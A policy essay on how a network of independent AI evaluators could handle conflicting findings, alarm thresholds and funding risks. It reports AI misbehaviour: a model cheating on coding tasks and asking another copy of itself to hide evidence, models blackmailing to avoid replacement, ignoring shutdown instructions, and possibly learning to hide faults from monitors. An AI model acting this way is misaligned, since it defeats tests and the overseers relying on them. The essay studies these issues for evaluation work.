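Once evaluators can publish without a developer's approval, some of their reports will contradict each other. Suppose the Kenyan institute and the Tanzanian language group both test whether a model helps with fraud in Kiswahili. The institute reports that the model complied with 4% of fraudulent requests, and the language group reports 19%. If they publish only these figures, readers can't tell whether one evaluator made a mistake or the two measured different things, and the developer will quote the 4%.

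### From separate findings to a joint account

The network could deal with this in four steps. First, before testing starts, each member would record its questions, its methods and the result that would make it raise an alarm. The secretariat would date each record and keep it sealed until every member had finished. The government institutes in the international network already accept part of this. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as a point of agreement that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

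The members then work separately and file their first findings before exchanging prompts, transcripts and marking instructions and trying each other's methods. If the Kenyan institute marked the Tanzanian group's transcripts by its own rules and got 13%, the prompts would account for 9 of the 15 percentage points between their results and the marking for the other 6. The Tanzanian group should mark the Kenyan transcripts too, because the size of each effect can depend on whether they change the prompts or the marking rules first.

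Finally, each member publishes its own findings, along with a short joint account of why the findings differ. In this case the account might explain that the Tanzanian group's prompts used street slang for forged documents, which the model's safeguards often missed, and that the group counted partial help as help. The developer would learn which safeguard to fix, which it couldn't have learned from either percentage. If the two members couldn't agree on the wording, each would write its own paragraph.

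European food law has a similar procedure. Article 30, which Britain's legislation website reproduces under *Section 3 Operation* (2019), requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for scientific opinions that conflict with its own. EFSA must contact the body that issued the conflicting opinion and make sure that they share all relevant information. If a serious disagreement remains and the other body is an EU agency, the two must either resolve it or give the European Commission a joint document on the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data.

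EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) records how such disputes ended. The first four arose between 2006 and 2014 and involved French and German agencies. Three are listed as "solved" and one, over the chemical bisphenol A, as "confirmed", meaning the disagreement remained. That is a decent record, though one can't tell from a list of outcomes whether anyone gave way for bad reasons.

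### Four kinds of disagreement

The joint account should sort each difference by what could resolve it.

| Kind | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The members tested different versions of the model | Sharing records, or testing the same version |
| Method | One wrote prompts in slang and the other translated them from English | Trying each method on the other's cases, or on planted flaws |
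| Interpretation | They disagree about whether obeying test prompts means the model would help real criminals | A new test for which they predict different results |
| Values | They disagree about whether 4% is low enough for release | No test; a public authority has to choose |

Sharing evidence doesn't always settle a disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, it is doubtful that real people start with the same beliefs. A security specialist and a sociologist may read the same transcript and expect different things to happen next.

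Bisphenol A, a chemical used in can linings and plastic containers, later caused a second dispute that involved several of these kinds of disagreement at once. EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) objected, and the two agencies set out their differences in a joint report. According to Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT), the main differences were over what counts as an adverse effect, whether to consider early changes in the body or only the final illness, which studies to consider, and how far animal results apply to people.

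EFSA had followed a protocol fixed in advance, according to *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2023), a commentary that favours EFSA's position. A protocol makes it harder to adjust methods to suit the results, but another agency can still reject those methods. EFSA had based its new limit on an increase in one type of immune cell. More research could show whether that increase makes people ill, but not whether a regulator should protect people from a change that might never do so.

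Evaluators may be tempted to present a difference in values as a difference in method, because the latter sounds more scientific. The network could ask each member which result would change its verdict. If two members name the same result, they can look for it. If a member can't name any, the dispute is probably about values, or the member is no longer open to changing its mind.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

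An evaluator can accept a developer's conclusion and still reject the argument for it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

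METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The lowest answer that employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

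The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. It asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and its title referred to the higher danger level that Anthropic was hoping to rule out. Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers. It reported that the five had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, yet Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

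METR also challenged Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction. It objected that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without arguing that AI would automate it before those fields.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In its review, METR therefore gave each main claim separate grades for its reasoning, its information and whether METR agreed with it. This is a good format for a network to copy, because a single grade would have looked like either an endorsement or a rejection.

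METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and finished two versions of the review on 27 April. The second version covered the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and dropped two objections because Anthropic was going to correct the miscounted answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The larger objections stayed. Anthropic would need a new survey, not just a text edit, to find out whether its staff meant 1% or 40%.

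METR advised readers to use the original version. METR had also published two versions of an earlier review, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and given the same advice. If evaluators published only their view of the corrected report, readers would not learn what had needed correcting, and developers could submit careless drafts without harming their reputation.

Still, this was one evaluator's opinion, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. A second reviewer might have decided that the survey was worthless, or that METR was asking too much of it. There may be no outside opinion on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it hasn't.

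### One model, three scores

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much evaluators could disagree even if they had identical data. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model attempted more than 100 coding tasks, and METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

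METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If three members of a network had each chosen a different rule, their highest headline figure would have been 24 times their lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest represents nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

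Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

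METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't far beyond competing models. A network could do better by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. It could also vary the instructions, since METR thinks their wording affects how often a model cheats. Until then, the joint account should print all three figures. A member that publishes only one should have recorded its scoring rule before the test, so that nobody suspects it of choosing the figure it preferred.

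Better scoring wouldn't settle how to interpret the internal incidents that OpenAI told METR about, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. Another evaluator could look at the same incidents and worry about the ones OpenAI hadn't noticed. METR partly anticipates this when it says that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them. The two evaluators could try to settle the matter by planting misbehaviour in OpenAI's internal systems and predicting how much of it the monitors would catch.

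### The dispute over scheming tests

In July 2025, twelve researchers at UK AISI criticised the branch of AI evaluation that tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting him.

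Summerfield and colleagues complained that scheming research relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described its results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. They also worried about groupthink, because a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers.

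The critics thought that some frightening results might only show a model struggling with contradictory instructions. A model told to finish a task at all costs and then told to shut down may sometimes ignore the second instruction. Conflicting instructions may also make a model waver in harmless cases, such as when it is told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better.

Several of the criticised researchers replied in Transformer's article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critics had lumped his work in with weaker studies, even though they had praised the control condition in his experiment. Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. He said the team had deliberately closed off the harmless options to show people what the risk looked like, but that the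 model could always have accepted being replaced. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, wished researchers in the field had more training in experimental design, but thought quick, rough studies would still be necessary because models change so fast.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. They largely agree about method, since both want better controls, and differ mainly over interpretation. Lynch's demonstration is good evidence that a model can blackmail someone under pressure, but poor evidence of how often a model would do so in an ordinary office. Many readers of the headlines took it as evidence of the latter. The two sides also differ in values. Some people would act on weak evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that high stakes don't justify judging evidence more generously. Both can be right if evaluators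 assess the probability of scheming strictly and still raise an alarm when it is low.

A joint experiment could settle part of the dispute over interpretation. Both sides would write pairs of scenarios with the same conflict between instructions, with one scenario about shutting the model down and the other about dessert. They would agree on how much pressure to apply and record their predictions. The critics' simpler explanation would be more plausible if models disobeyed equally often in both scenarios, and less plausible if they disobeyed much more often in the one about shutdown.

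### When opponents work together

Summerfield and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 to examine whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, counting either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events in general.

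The participants had eight weeks to read, debate and make forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the worried group's was still more than 160 times as high. Some of this movement was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

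Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This suggests that better evaluations may not produce much agreement about AI risk.

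Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They differed in more basic assumptions, such as whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust an argument with many steps. They were much closer on the broader question of how likely a range of severe harms from AI was over the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

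*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament. Specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

Evaluators usually argue about narrower questions, where collaboration may work better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but they often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One team found that its choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict. Most participants found these projects harder than ordinary ones but thought the research was better. The survey probably overstates the method's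 benefits, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

A network should judge a joint account of a disagreement by whether it explains why members disagree, even if they still disagree afterwards. If the secretariat had to report how many disputes it resolved each year, its staff would soon press members to compromise.

### A single consensus report

Climate science relies on a single assessment instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks hundreds of scientists to review the published research and write a joint report. They rate their confidence in the main findings based on the quality of the evidence and how much researchers agree. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for ministers to dismiss a summary their own government approved, an advantage that no network of separate evaluators would have.

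But a consensus may leave out whatever its authors can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster, because the authors didn't think the published research supported an estimate. The summary mentioned the exclusion, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Line-by-line approval by governments also lets politics influence the text. In 2014 governments removed from one summary the charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the longer report.

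The IPCC has since found a better way to report an uncertain danger. In its 2021 assessment, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, but said it couldn't rule out a rise of almost 2 metres.

An AI network could publish a shared summary, as the IPCC does, without the line-by-line veto. Members would list the findings that all of them accepted and state how confident they were, and each could still publish a warning that the others rejected. The network couldn't follow the IPCC's timetable, because the panel spends several years on each assessment and draws on thousands of existing studies, while AI evaluators may have two weeks with a model that no outsider has studied.

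### How many alarms are enough

A regulator may have to decide whether a model can go on sale while the evaluators still disagree. If it waits for them to agree before blocking a model, it will stop fewer safe models by mistake and its decisions will be easier to defend in court, but it will also let more dangerous models through.

Each of the five invented evaluators from earlier has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one in a sound model. The table compares the results if their errors are independent with the results if they share some errors. In the shared case, all five miss the same 40% of flaws, as before. A faulty tool that they all use also makes them raise the same false alarm in 4% of sound models, and each raises a false alarm of its own in about another 1%.

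| Alarms needed | Flaws caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Flaws caught, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 23% | 58% | 9% |
| Two | 47% | 2% | 49% | 4% |
| Three | 16% | 0.1% | 30% | 4% |
| All five | 0.2% | Almost none | 2% | 4% |

Acting only when every evaluator raises an alarm would be almost the same as having no evaluators. Whether to act on one alarm or require two is a harder choice, and it depends on how much worse it is to miss a flawed model than to stop a sound one. If 100 out of 1,000 models have the flaw and the evaluators' errors are independent, acting on one alarm catches 36 more flawed models than requiring two, but it also stops 183 more sound ones. Acting on one alarm is then the better rule if missing a flawed model is more than about five times as bad as stopping a sound one. If only 10 of the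 1,000 models have the flaw, it has to be more than 56 times as bad.

Waiting for a second alarm removes nine-tenths of the false alarms when evaluators err independently, but only about half when they share errors. With shared errors, waiting for a third alarm removes almost none of the rest. A regulator that sees three members agree should therefore ask whether they used the same grader before treating their agreement as strong confirmation.

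Acting on a single alarm also lets the most worried member decide, and that member may be worried because it has overestimated the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse* discusses this problem for groups in which anyone can act alone. Members of such groups can correct for it by being slower to act, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has often overvalued the prize. But if the regulator's rule already allows for false alarms, members who also hold back will correct for the same problem twice. It would be better for them to report exactly what they found.

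The best rule may be to act on a single member's alarm only after other members have confirmed it. Confirming a flaw that someone has described is usually much easier than finding it. Suppose the checkers confirm 90% of real flaws and wrongly confirm 10% of false ones. This rule would then catch 75% of flaws with about 2% false alarms, while requiring two members to find the flaw separately would catch 47%. The checkers' rates are invented too, and checkers who shared the first member's faulty tool would do much worse.

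More evaluators would also help. With ten independent evaluators, requiring two alarms before acting would catch 85% of flaws with a 9% false alarm rate, which is better on both counts than acting on one alarm out of five.

### Choosing the rule before the results

If two of five members raise an alarm and there is no agreed rule for responding, the developer will argue that a majority found nothing, and its critics will argue that one warning was enough. The regulator could justify either decision, so the outcome would probably depend on who had more influence at the time. A rule chosen in advance is set before anyone knows which model it will help.

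The rule has to specify what counts as an alarm, which members count as separate, who checks the claim, how long they have, and what happens to the model in the meantime. If the model goes on sale while everyone waits for more evidence, the regulator has in effect decided that it is safe.

Different harms need different rules. A single alarm about biological weapons might delay a release for 14 days while other members check it, and a confirmed alarm might delay the release until the developer fixes the flaw. For misleading advice to customers, one alarm might lead only to a public warning, because the regulator could order a correction later. The regulator should be able to depart from these rules in an unforeseen emergency, provided it publishes its reasons.

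The rule also needs revising as the network grows. If a regulator acts on any single alarm, going from five independent members to ten would raise the share of sound models it stops from 23% to 40%, even if the new members are as careful as the old ones.

In December 2024, the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, although the two agencies had not resolved their documented disagreement about it. The Commission may have been wrong about the danger, but it at least knew from the agencies' joint document what the dispute was about.

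### Manufactured doubt, false balance and delay

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Cigarette makers didn't have to prove that smoking was safe as long as the public believed that experts were still arguing about it. If a network of evaluators publishes its disagreements, AI developers could use them to cast the same kind of doubt on evidence that their systems are unsafe.

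Something like this happened on a small scale with *Lessons from a Chimp*. Summerfield and colleagues called for better methods "precisely because we think these risks should be taken seriously". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said their paper showed the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". He had a point about some of the press coverage, but he left out the critics' reason for writing. Keeping the dispute private would not have been safer, because the studies would still have been weak and a company's lawyers would eventually have found the faults.

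The joint account offers some protection against selective quotation if it begins with what every member accepts. If a developer quotes a dissent about how to score cheating, readers can then see on the same page that the dissenter agrees the model cheats. Each dissent should also name the finding it disputes and disclose who funds the dissenter. The rule for when to act matters more. If the regulator needs a majority of five evaluators, a company can block action by keeping three of them unsure, whereas if one confirmed alarm is enough, the regulator can act even when the others are uncertain.

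False balance is another problem, because a reporter who quotes one member on each side can make an eight-to-one dispute look even. The joint account should therefore state how many members hold each view. It should also state what each member tested and how, since the count can mislead if the eight used the same automated grader. The secretariat should put all of this in the first paragraph, where a reporter with an hour to write will see it.

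METR, working alone, took 52 days from the official start of its R&D review to the finished versions, and it reviewed only part of one report. A network can't fit a full joint account into the two weeks before a release. Members could publish their separate findings by the deadline, with a one-page list of their differences, and finish the full account within 60 days. The regulator would apply its rule to the first findings and any checks completed by then. If a member missed the deadline, the others would publish without it, so that nobody could hold up a warning by asking for more time.

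## Surviving the loss of a funder

The Tanzanian language group that found the model complying with 19% of fraudulent requests has enough money for one more year. If it then closes, nobody will be left to defend the finding or run the same tests on the next model. This could happen even if its funder is pleased with the work.

### How the money ends

Many evaluators depend on grants that run out quickly. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for AI evaluation research in 2025, it expected each grant to be between $200,000 and $5 million and to last six months to two years. A group with a one-year grant has to start applying for the next one before it has published much.

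Government evaluators usually depend on a yearly budget, which may be late. Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the US government's 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

Politicians can also cut an evaluator's budget to punish it. This motive is hard to prove, because they can say they were saving money. Lawsuits and official investigations can ruin an evaluator that has kept all its funders, because it has to pay lawyers even if it wins. Donors may also become poorer. Many donors interested in AI safety made money from technology companies, so a crash in AI shares could reduce their gifts just when developers were also cutting their spending on safety.

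### What evaluators live on now

CAISI, the American government's institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Federal Budget IQ reports that for 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it on the centre.

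The president's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding to $28 million while cutting laboratory programmes at NIST, its parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11 million, slightly above the other figures. Congress had not decided on the request by 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft.

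Congress also has not written the centre into law. The Commerce Department set it up under President Biden, and a future secretary could probably close it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

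Obernolte now hopes to pass a bill authorising $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if he succeeds, Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills.

Britain's AI Security Institute is richer but has no founding law either. It is part of a government department, so ministers could reorganise it. If its budget is eight times the American centre's, it gets about $80 million (roughly £60 million) a year. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would triple the institute's budget if spent in a single year, or raise it by about half if spread over four years.

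METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and $71 million in commitments over about six months of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a commitment is a promise that may cover several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. That was more than METR's total contributions for the year, so at least part of it must have counted towards another year. If the $71 million has to last three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, which is still well above METR's 2024 contributions.

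METR now has more than a dozen named supporters, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. This is much safer than having one, but a cut to the institute's budget could hurt both METR and the institute, which is itself an evaluator. Epoch AI seems to depend more heavily on one donor. Its *Funders* page lists at least five grants since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). They total $34.6 million, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026.

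For-profit evaluators can raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Investors can't easily take their money back, but they will want the company to find paying customers, and AI developers are the obvious ones.

### Four institutions under threat

**The Office of Technology Assessment** advised the US Congress on science and technology for more than twenty years. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it cost a little over $20 million a year. After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995.

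Critics said the OTA's reports took too long and duplicated the work of other agencies. Some of its defenders blamed its closure on resentment over its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Saving money was probably a bigger reason, because Republicans had promised to cut Congress's spending and also made deep cuts to its main audit agency. Some Republicans fought to save the OTA, and the House at one point voted to keep it on a smaller budget.

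Congress shut down the OTA by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it. This worked because the OTA had no other funder. CAISSI would be in the same position if Obernolte's bill passed, so a government member of the network needs a second source of money as well as a law establishing it.

**JASON**, a group of independent scientists, has advised the American government on defence and other technical questions since 1960. In March 2019 the Defense Department decided not to renew its contract and gave it about a month to wind up. The department said it expected to need only one more study and that ending the contract made economic sense. Some observers suspected that officials had tired of independent advice. Nobody has proved either explanation, but JASON had fallen out with a sponsor before. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, withdrew its support after JASON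 refused to admit members DARPA had chosen, and another Pentagon office took over as sponsor.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons and already used JASON's studies, rescued the group in 2019. Other agencies had been ordering their JASON studies through the Defense Department's contract, so its end threatened those studies too. A network should therefore have a separate contract with each major funder and ask each for a year's notice before leaving, since few organisations will find a new funder in a month.

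The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, is funded by a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. In May 2025 the House nevertheless passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, ended the fee and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Supporters said the board duplicated the SEC's work and burdened companies. Opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and that audits would get worse.

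The plan failed because Republicans were using a special procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, and the Senate's parliamentarian advised that abolishing the PCAOB didn't qualify. The SEC later approved a smaller budget for the board. A levy protects an evaluator from yearly budget fights but not from a majority that wants to change the law. A network would be safer if two or more countries collected levies for it, since they would be unlikely to repeal them at the same time.

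**The Stanford Internet Observatory** opened in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, including election rumours and the sexual exploitation of children. Its election work led to lawsuits and an investigation by House Republicans, who accused it of helping the government censor Americans. Defending it reportedly cost Stanford millions of dollars. By June 2024 its founding director had left, the university had not renewed the contracts of several staff, and the newsletter Platformer had reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory.

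Stanford denied that outside pressure was responsible. It said the observatory's founding grants were about to run out and some of its work, including research on child safety, would continue. Both accounts could be right, since the grants were ending and raising new ones is harder for a project that may spend the next few years in court.

Few evaluators have a university to pay their lawyers, and even Stanford had reasons to avoid another round of lawsuits. A pluralist network should have a fund reserved for legal defence. The fund should cover official demands for documents as well as lawsuits, because a four-person group could spend months answering such demands even if no one accused it of breaking the law.

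### Six funders, or two?

Suppose a pluralist network has a budget of $100 million from six sources. To measure how concentrated the money is, we can square each source's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the effective number of funders.

| Source | $ million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Developer levy | 30 | 0.09 |
| Government X | 20 | 0.04 |
| Government Y | 10 | 0.01 |
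| Foundation A | 20 | 0.04 |
| Foundation B | 10 | 0.01 |
| International dues | 10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 0.20 |

The effective number is 1/0.20, or 5. In other words, the money is as spread out as it would be with five equal funders.

But this calculation treats the sources as unrelated. If both foundations' wealth comes from AI shares, a crash in those shares would reduce funding from the foundations and the levy at the same time. The three sources would then behave like a single funder with 60% of the budget, and the effective number of funders would fall to 1/(0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10²), or about 2.4.

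Which funding sources belong in the same group depends on the threat. If the levy exists under government X's laws, that government could repeal it and withdraw its own contribution in the same year, so it would control 50% of the money.

| Threat | Largest share that could go at once | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Any one source leaves for its own reasons | 30% | 5.0 |
| Government X turns against the network | 50% | 3.1 |
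| AI shares crash | 60% | 2.4 |

A network could also make itself look safer than it is by counting each developer separately. With five developers paying $6 million each, the effective number of funders would be 7.8, even though one vote in a legislature could end all five payments. The network should publish the effective number for each threat and use the lowest when it plans its reserves.

Some of METR's supporters already share this kind of exposure. METR now refuses donations from AI companies' employees, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to them as long as they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. But the ban doesn't exclude investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, made his fortune at Google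 and invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led that round. A fall in AI shares could therefore affect several of METR's supporters at once, although both men have other wealth. These investments don't show that either man has influenced METR's findings.

The effective number leaves out how likely each loss is and how much warning the network would get. It also treats all money as interchangeable. If foundation B pays only for research on biological weapons, its $10 million can't keep the Brazilian trade union institute open.

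### What protection costs

| Protection | What it helps with most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | A sudden loss that another funder can replace | Money sits unused while models go untested |
| Endowment | Yearly budgets and short grants | A very large sum at the start |
| Staggered multi-year grants | Many grants ending together | Priorities change slowly |
| Statutory levy | Donors who lose interest | Years of lobbying for a law that may not last |
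| Cap on each funder's share | Dependence on one payer | The network turns money away |
| Succession agreement | Losing staff and data when a member closes | Fewer separate evaluators |

Suppose the network needs at least $60 million a year to keep its staff, secure rooms and most important tests. In the worst case, a crash wipes out the levy and both foundations' grants, leaving $40 million a year. If finding new funders takes 18 months, the network needs a reserve of $30 million. It could build one in six years by saving 5% of its budget every year.

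Donors may ask why a network with $30 million in the bank needs more from them. Publishing the calculation behind the reserve would help, as would fixed rules for spending and refilling it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that lawmakers set such rules in advance for a compulsory fund, along with rules for handling insolvency. The reserve shouldn't be invested in AI shares, or it will lose value in the same crash it is meant to cover. This is also a reason to limit how much of it goes into ordinary American index funds, which have a lot of their money in large technology companies.

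An **endowment** is money that an organisation invests, spending only the returns. At a typical spending rate of 4% a year, the network would need $1.5 billion to cover its $60 million minimum. That is 21 times what METR raised in its best six months. Donors who expect the greatest dangers from AI within ten years would also have good reason to pay for tests now instead of investing to fund tests forever. A smaller endowment would make more sense. With $100 million, the network could spend $4 million a year on its public records, archive and legal defence, even if its other funding ended.

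**Staggered grants** need no extra money. If all the network's grants last two years and start in the same month, the whole $100 million comes up for renewal at once. If they last four years and a quarter end each year, only $25 million is at risk in any year. Foundations can agree to this fairly easily, but many governments can't promise money that a legislature hasn't yet approved. Long grants also favour existing members. If a new kind of AI system appears in the first year, the network may not be able to move much money towards evaluating it until the third or fourth, and a promising newcomer would also have to wait.

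A **statutory levy** brings in money even if every donor loses interest, but it can shrink with the industry. If developers pay a percentage of what they spend on AI and that spending halves, so does the levy. Basing the levy on average spending over three years would limit the fall in the first year to 17%. Developers would then pay a larger share of their current spending when they could least afford it, and would no doubt complain to legislators, who could repeal the levy.

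### Why a cap can backfire

Capping each funder's share at 20% would reduce the $100 million budget to $75 million. Only the levy is above 20% now, and cutting it to $20 million would remove $10 million. But government X and foundation A would then exceed 20% of the smaller total. To satisfy the cap, all three would have to come down to $15 million each.

The network would give up a quarter of its money to raise its effective number of funders from 5 to 5.8. That would do even less to protect it from an AI crash, because the levy and the two foundations would still provide 53% of the budget. A cap can also do harm after a funder leaves. If government X withdrew its $20 million, the levy's share would rise from 30% to 37.5%, and a strict cap would force the network to refuse money when it most needed it.

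It would be better to accept the extra $25 million and put it in the reserve. The network would still learn to operate on $75 million, and its reserve would reach $30 million in about 14 months instead of six years. After that, it could spend the extra money on projects it could stop without dismissing permanent staff. If a large funder left, the board could suspend the cap for two years.

### Money that is hard to withdraw

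Every protection that stops a funder from punishing honest work also makes it harder for the funder to stop paying for bad work. Suppose an evaluator with a four-year grant publishes careless reports in its first year. Its funder would normally withdraw its money, and fear of losing funding is one reason evaluators take care. If the funder can't withdraw, it may also stop reading the reports.

The contracts could let a funder stop paying if the network's review panel found serious misconduct, such as invented data. The funder could bring evidence to the panel but couldn't decide the case itself. This would deal with fraud, but an evaluator that follows every rule and never finds anything useful could still keep its grant for up to three more years. That risk seems acceptable for ordinary testing, because the grant will eventually come up for renewal. An endowment has no renewal, which is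 another reason to endow only the archive, the records and the legal fund.

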